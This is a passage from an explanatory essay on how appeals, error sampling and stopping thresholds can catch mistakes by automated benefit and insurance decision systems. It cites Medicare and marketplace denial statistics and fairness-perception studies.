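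Finally, the agency needs a deadline for deciding appeals. Abiri wants short, published time limits, and argues that silence should not count as a refusal. The agency could allow itself 14 days for an ordinary appeal and 72 hours if the claimant faces eviction. If it misses the deadline, it could pay the claimant until it decides. It would lose some money on people who turn out to be ineligible, but without these payments only claimants would be hurt by its delays.

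### Explaining one decision or publishing the rules

An organisation may be unable to explain each automated decision because there are too many or the model is too complicated. Abiri thinks it can then publish principles that state what the system is for, what it will not do and which factors matter. He would still have the organisation send short letters about decisions with serious consequences and let people contest those decisions.

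Published principles and individual explanations expose different mistakes. An individual explanation could show the woman that the software misread her bank balance, which published principles would not. A charity that reads the principles could notice that the agency counts a partner's savings when the statute does not, and challenge that rule on behalf of everyone it affects. A platform might reasonably publish only principles for how it ranks posts, since few people would read a letter about every ranking, but an agency that refuses people money for rent should provide both.

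The form of an individual explanation matters too. For an experiment described below, Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, wrote two letters to a mother whose child had not got a daycare place. One said that the centres she had chosen were full. The other said that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away. The second letter helps her with her next application, but the first is more useful for an appeal because she can ring the centres to check whether they were full.

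### How few errors appeals correct

If 5% of the agency's 10,000 wrongly refused claimants appeal and 80% of those win, the agency corrects 400 errors and leaves 9,600 uncorrected. Both rates are assumed. Real rates are available for American health insurance, although people as well as software make the decisions there.

Most of the figures concern Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in whole or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5%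 of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

The rates were higher for stays in skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after leaving hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the US health department's inspector general, examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed.

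Appeals are far rarer in the plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counted about 85 million refused claims from providers in the insurers' networks. Patients appealed about 263,000 of them, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the refusals they reconsidered. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim, so some of the 85 million refusals may have cost the patient nothing.

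The table applies each pair of rates to the agency's 10,000 wrongful refusals.

| Source of the rates | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 5% | 80% | 400 | 9,600 |
| Medicare Advantage, all care | 11.5% | 80.7% | 928 | 9,072 |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 1,710 | 8,290 |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 0.3% | 34% | about 10 | about 9,990 |

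The insurance rates cover all refusals, both correct and incorrect, and people with a good case may be more likely to appeal and to win. But even if wrongly refused claimants appealed at twice the rate of Medicare Advantage patients and won every appeal, 7,700 errors would remain uncorrected.

The success rate also doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Out of every 100 nursing facility refusals, patients appealed 18 and insurers reversed about 17. The share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if none of the other 82 patients had a good case, to about 99%, if all of them did.

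Even the reversals are hard to interpret, because some patients win by sending a document that was missing the first time, and insurers may give in to avoid a second review. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that in Medicare Advantage, a refusal the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's published quality rating. The same analysis gives much lower success rates for other care after a hospital stay, with 43% for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals.

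Automatic outside review may improve the insurer's own decisions. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, where outside medical review is automatic. They reversed a smaller share in two markets without it: 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans. The three markets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Automatic review also spares people from appealing twice. In the HealthCare.gov plans, patients took only about 4% of their failed appeals to an outside reviewer.

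Outside review of content moderation is even rarer than internal appeals, of which users made 165 million in two years. According to the European Commission, independent bodies in the EU reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) reports that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, complained that platforms did too little to tell users about their rights.

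The benefits agency can estimate how many wrong refusals go unappealed by having its appeal reviewers examine 500 random refusals that nobody appealed. At ten minutes each, this would take about 83 hours. If the reviewers reverse 25, about 5% of the unappealed refusals are probably wrong, regardless of how often appeals succeed.

### Who does not appeal

Many people don't know that they can challenge a decision. In a 2023 survey cited in KFF's analysis of marketplace plans, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Among people with marketplace plans, 34% believed they had this right.

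Refusals and challenges also vary with income. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found that insurers refused 2.11% of claims from households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% of those from households earning $100,000 or more. Patients with low incomes, and their doctors, are also less likely to challenge a refusal, according to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*. OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025) reports that their challenges succeed about 48% of the time, compared with 52% for households earning over $100,000. Because this gap is small, most of the disadvantage comes from poorer patients getting more refusals and being less likely to challenge them.

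Appeals also take time and money. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites an estimate that appealing costs health providers roughly half the revenue at stake, which gives them little reason to appeal when the bill is small. Patients may appeal more often when a refusal matters to them. AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026) describes a survey of privately insured adults in which nearly half of those affected by a denial never appealed. That implies far more appeals than insurers' own figures do, perhaps because people remember the refusals that hurt them.

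Benefit claimants may appeal less often than patients, since few of them have anyone like a doctor's office to appeal for them. The agency could make appealing easier by putting a phone number on the refusal letter and letting the claimant appeal in one call. It should also compare appeal rates by language, disability and type of claim. If one group rarely appeals, the agency should recheck more of that group's refusals instead of assuming its members are satisfied.

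### Finding the other people with the same problem

In the earlier example, 6,000 of the agency's 10,000 wrongful refusals came from a single fault, which counted a child's savings as the parent's. At the assumed rates, 240 of these 6,000 people would win their appeals. If the agency corrected only those 240 claims, the other 5,760 people would still not get their money. Australia's welfare department did much the same when it lost Robodebt cases but kept averaging other people's incomes.

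If the agency instead searches for the same fault, it can correct all 6,000. With the 160 successful appeals about other errors, that makes 6,160 corrections, compared with 400 from appeals alone.

The search could work like this:

1. The reviewer records why the appeal succeeded. The software may have misread a fact or applied a wrong rule, or the claimant may have sent new evidence.
2. Unless only new evidence changed the result, a programmer works out which other claims the fault could have affected, such as every refusal since 1 June that counted a child's account.
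3. Caseworkers redo those claims, or a random sample if there are too many to redo quickly.
4. The agency pays everyone whom it wrongly refused, with arrears, without waiting for them to appeal.
5. It publishes the fault, the number of people affected and the change it made.

Abiri recommends a public register of appeals and any rule changes that resulted from them. This would make it harder to run appeals for show, because readers could see whether the same fault kept recurring.

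Appeals reveal common faults but often miss rare ones. Under the assumed rates, each wrongly refused person has a 4% chance of appealing and winning. If a fault affects 300 people, at least one of them will almost certainly win. If it affects 20, there is a 44% chance that none will, leaving the agency without a successful appeal from which to start looking for the fault.

Some problems also don't show up in any single appeal. HHS OIG found that insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. There may be a medical reason for the difference, but an insurer that looked at one appeal at a time would never see the difference at all. The report also found that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed refusals made by one contractor, naviHealth, which handled half of all the requests.

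### Deciding in advance when to stop the software

After finding the 95% reversal rate, HHS OIG recommended that the agency that runs Medicare fix whatever was going wrong in insurers' initial reviews. The agency did not explicitly agree or disagree. KFF also notes that the federal government has not used the marketplace refusal data to oversee insurers.

An agency is more likely to act if it has committed to doing so beforehand. Medicare already uses a fixed threshold to decide when to relax its checks. Under a December 2025 rule described in KFF's analysis of Medicare Advantage, some suppliers of medical equipment no longer need prior authorization, for example if Medicare has approved at least 90% of their requests. The benefits agency could use thresholds to decide when its software needs more checking or must stop. The numbers below are invented.

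| Result | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| More than 20 errors in a monthly sample of 1,000 refusals | Find the cause within a month and double the sample |
| More than 40 errors in that sample | Stop the software from refusing claims |
| An appeal shows that a rule in the software is unlawful | Stop using the rule that day and search for similar cases |
| More than half of a month's appeals succeed | Have outside inspectors redo 500 refusals that nobody appealed |
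| More than 10% of appeals miss their deadline | Stop automated refusals until the backlog is gone |

A high success rate on appeal leads only to an inspection, because it can have innocent causes. A low rate should not be reassuring, because the agency can produce it by rejecting good appeals. No numerical threshold applies to an unlawful rule, because one proven case is enough.

These limits would stop the agency in the running example from automating refusals. One in 20 of its refusals is wrong, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 errors, and the count would exceed 40 in about nine months out of ten. The software could still approve claims, but officials would have to decide the 200,000 a year that it now refuses. At ten minutes each, this would take about 21 full-time staff. If the agency has no plan for finding them, its director will be tempted to ignore the threshold, and if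 she enforces it, claimants will face long waits.

Someone outside the team that runs the software should confirm that a threshold has been crossed and decide when the software may restart. For example, the agency could require two new monthly samples with no more than 20 errors each.

### Whether people accept the process

The agency may also want to know whether people think it has the right to decide as it does. Research shows that reasons and outcomes affect people's views, but there is less evidence that people notice how well a system works.

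In *AI and Collective Decisions (2026)*, participants gave interviews, voted or did both as part of a group decision process. They said their willingness to abide by the results depended less on whether they agreed with the decisions than on whether the decisions seemed justified and transparent. Several did not think majority support was enough to justify a decision. But one participant admitted, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". These self-reports don't show how much winning affected the group as a whole.

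Opposition to machine decisions may have grown. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom (2025)* surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland before the launch of ChatGPT, and about as many afterwards, on decisions such as loans, hiring, medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners. The share who found it completely unacceptable for AI to decide rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. The timing does not prove that chatbots caused the change.

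People can also be very tolerant of errors that affect others. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance (2025)* asked a nationally representative sample of Finns how many innocent travellers a system could justifiably flag while looking for criminals and terrorists. Respondents accepted even very high numbers. But Finns tend to trust their government, and few would have expected the system to flag them, so their approval is weak evidence that the system is fair to the people it flags.

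The most detailed evidence on explanations comes from Henning and Langenbach's experiment with 4,250 people in Germany. Each read about a refugee who wanted to move to another reception centre, a mother who wanted a daycare place and a student who had applied for a master's course. Participants were told, at random, either that an official had made the decisions or that the process was fully automated. They also saw one of five kinds of explanation, then rated the fairness of each decision on a seven-point scale.

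Without any reasons, automated decisions scored about 0.58 points lower than human ones. The table shows how much different explanations raised the scores.

| Explanation | Human decisions | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The general criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
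| The general criteria and the reason in this case | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Giving the reason in the particular case narrowed the gap between human and automated decisions to 0.17 points. It also raised the score of an automated decision about twice as much as having an official decide without giving reasons. This suggests that an agency that wants acceptance may gain more from better letters than from having officials make the decisions. But even the sentence about regulations raised the scores, although it told people nothing about the decision. An agency could exploit this by sending letters that sound official and explain nothing. The participants were also judging strangers' cases, with no money or daycare place of their own at stake.

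Hearing about an audit can also affect people's views. In *Trust in the Count* (2024), Jaffe and colleagues showed 2,000 Americans descriptions of election audits. Who conducted the audit and how officials announced the results affected people's confidence more than the size of the discrepancy it found. This suggests that people may respond more to the appearance of an audit than to its findings. But the audits were hypothetical, so the experiment does not show that a real one would reassure voters after a bitter election. There is less evidence on audits of AI, though in one experiment an explanation based on a system's certification narrowed the fairness gap between AI and human decisions.

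Studies have found mixed evidence on whether giving people a chance to be heard makes decisions seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach cite a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues in which a hearing made automated legal decisions seem fairer. But when Vaccaro and colleagues tested several kinds of appeal against Facebook moderation decisions in 2020, none made users see the process as fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. People may value a hearing before a decision more than a form to fill in afterwards, or the Facebook users may have doubted that the company would listen. This result isn't a reason to drop appeals, since their purpose is to correct mistakes.

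In another 2020 experiment, Wang and colleagues found that online workers rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than the effect of learning that the algorithm was very biased against particular groups.

This makes it easy for the benefits agency to get a flattering survey result. It approves 80% of claims. If 90% of approved claimants accept its process, but only 20% of refused claimants do, a survey of all claimants will show 76% acceptance. The agency should publish the two groups' answers separately.

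Honesty about errors could also lower an agency's ratings. Engel points out that the public may not notice whether government is good or bad, and that transparency can reduce trust by making occasional mistakes widely known. An agency that publishes its 10,000 errors may be less popular than one that has never counted its own, even if it treats claimants better.

The agency can test whether people's acceptance of the process varies with the quality of its decisions. It could describe the process to two random groups, telling one that 5% of refusals are wrong and the other that 0.5% are. It could also survey refused claimants after caseworkers have redone their cases but before they learn the result, and compare acceptance among those wrongly and rightly refused. If acceptance is about the same in each comparison, the agency can use surveys to improve its letters, but not to show that its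 decisions are sound.
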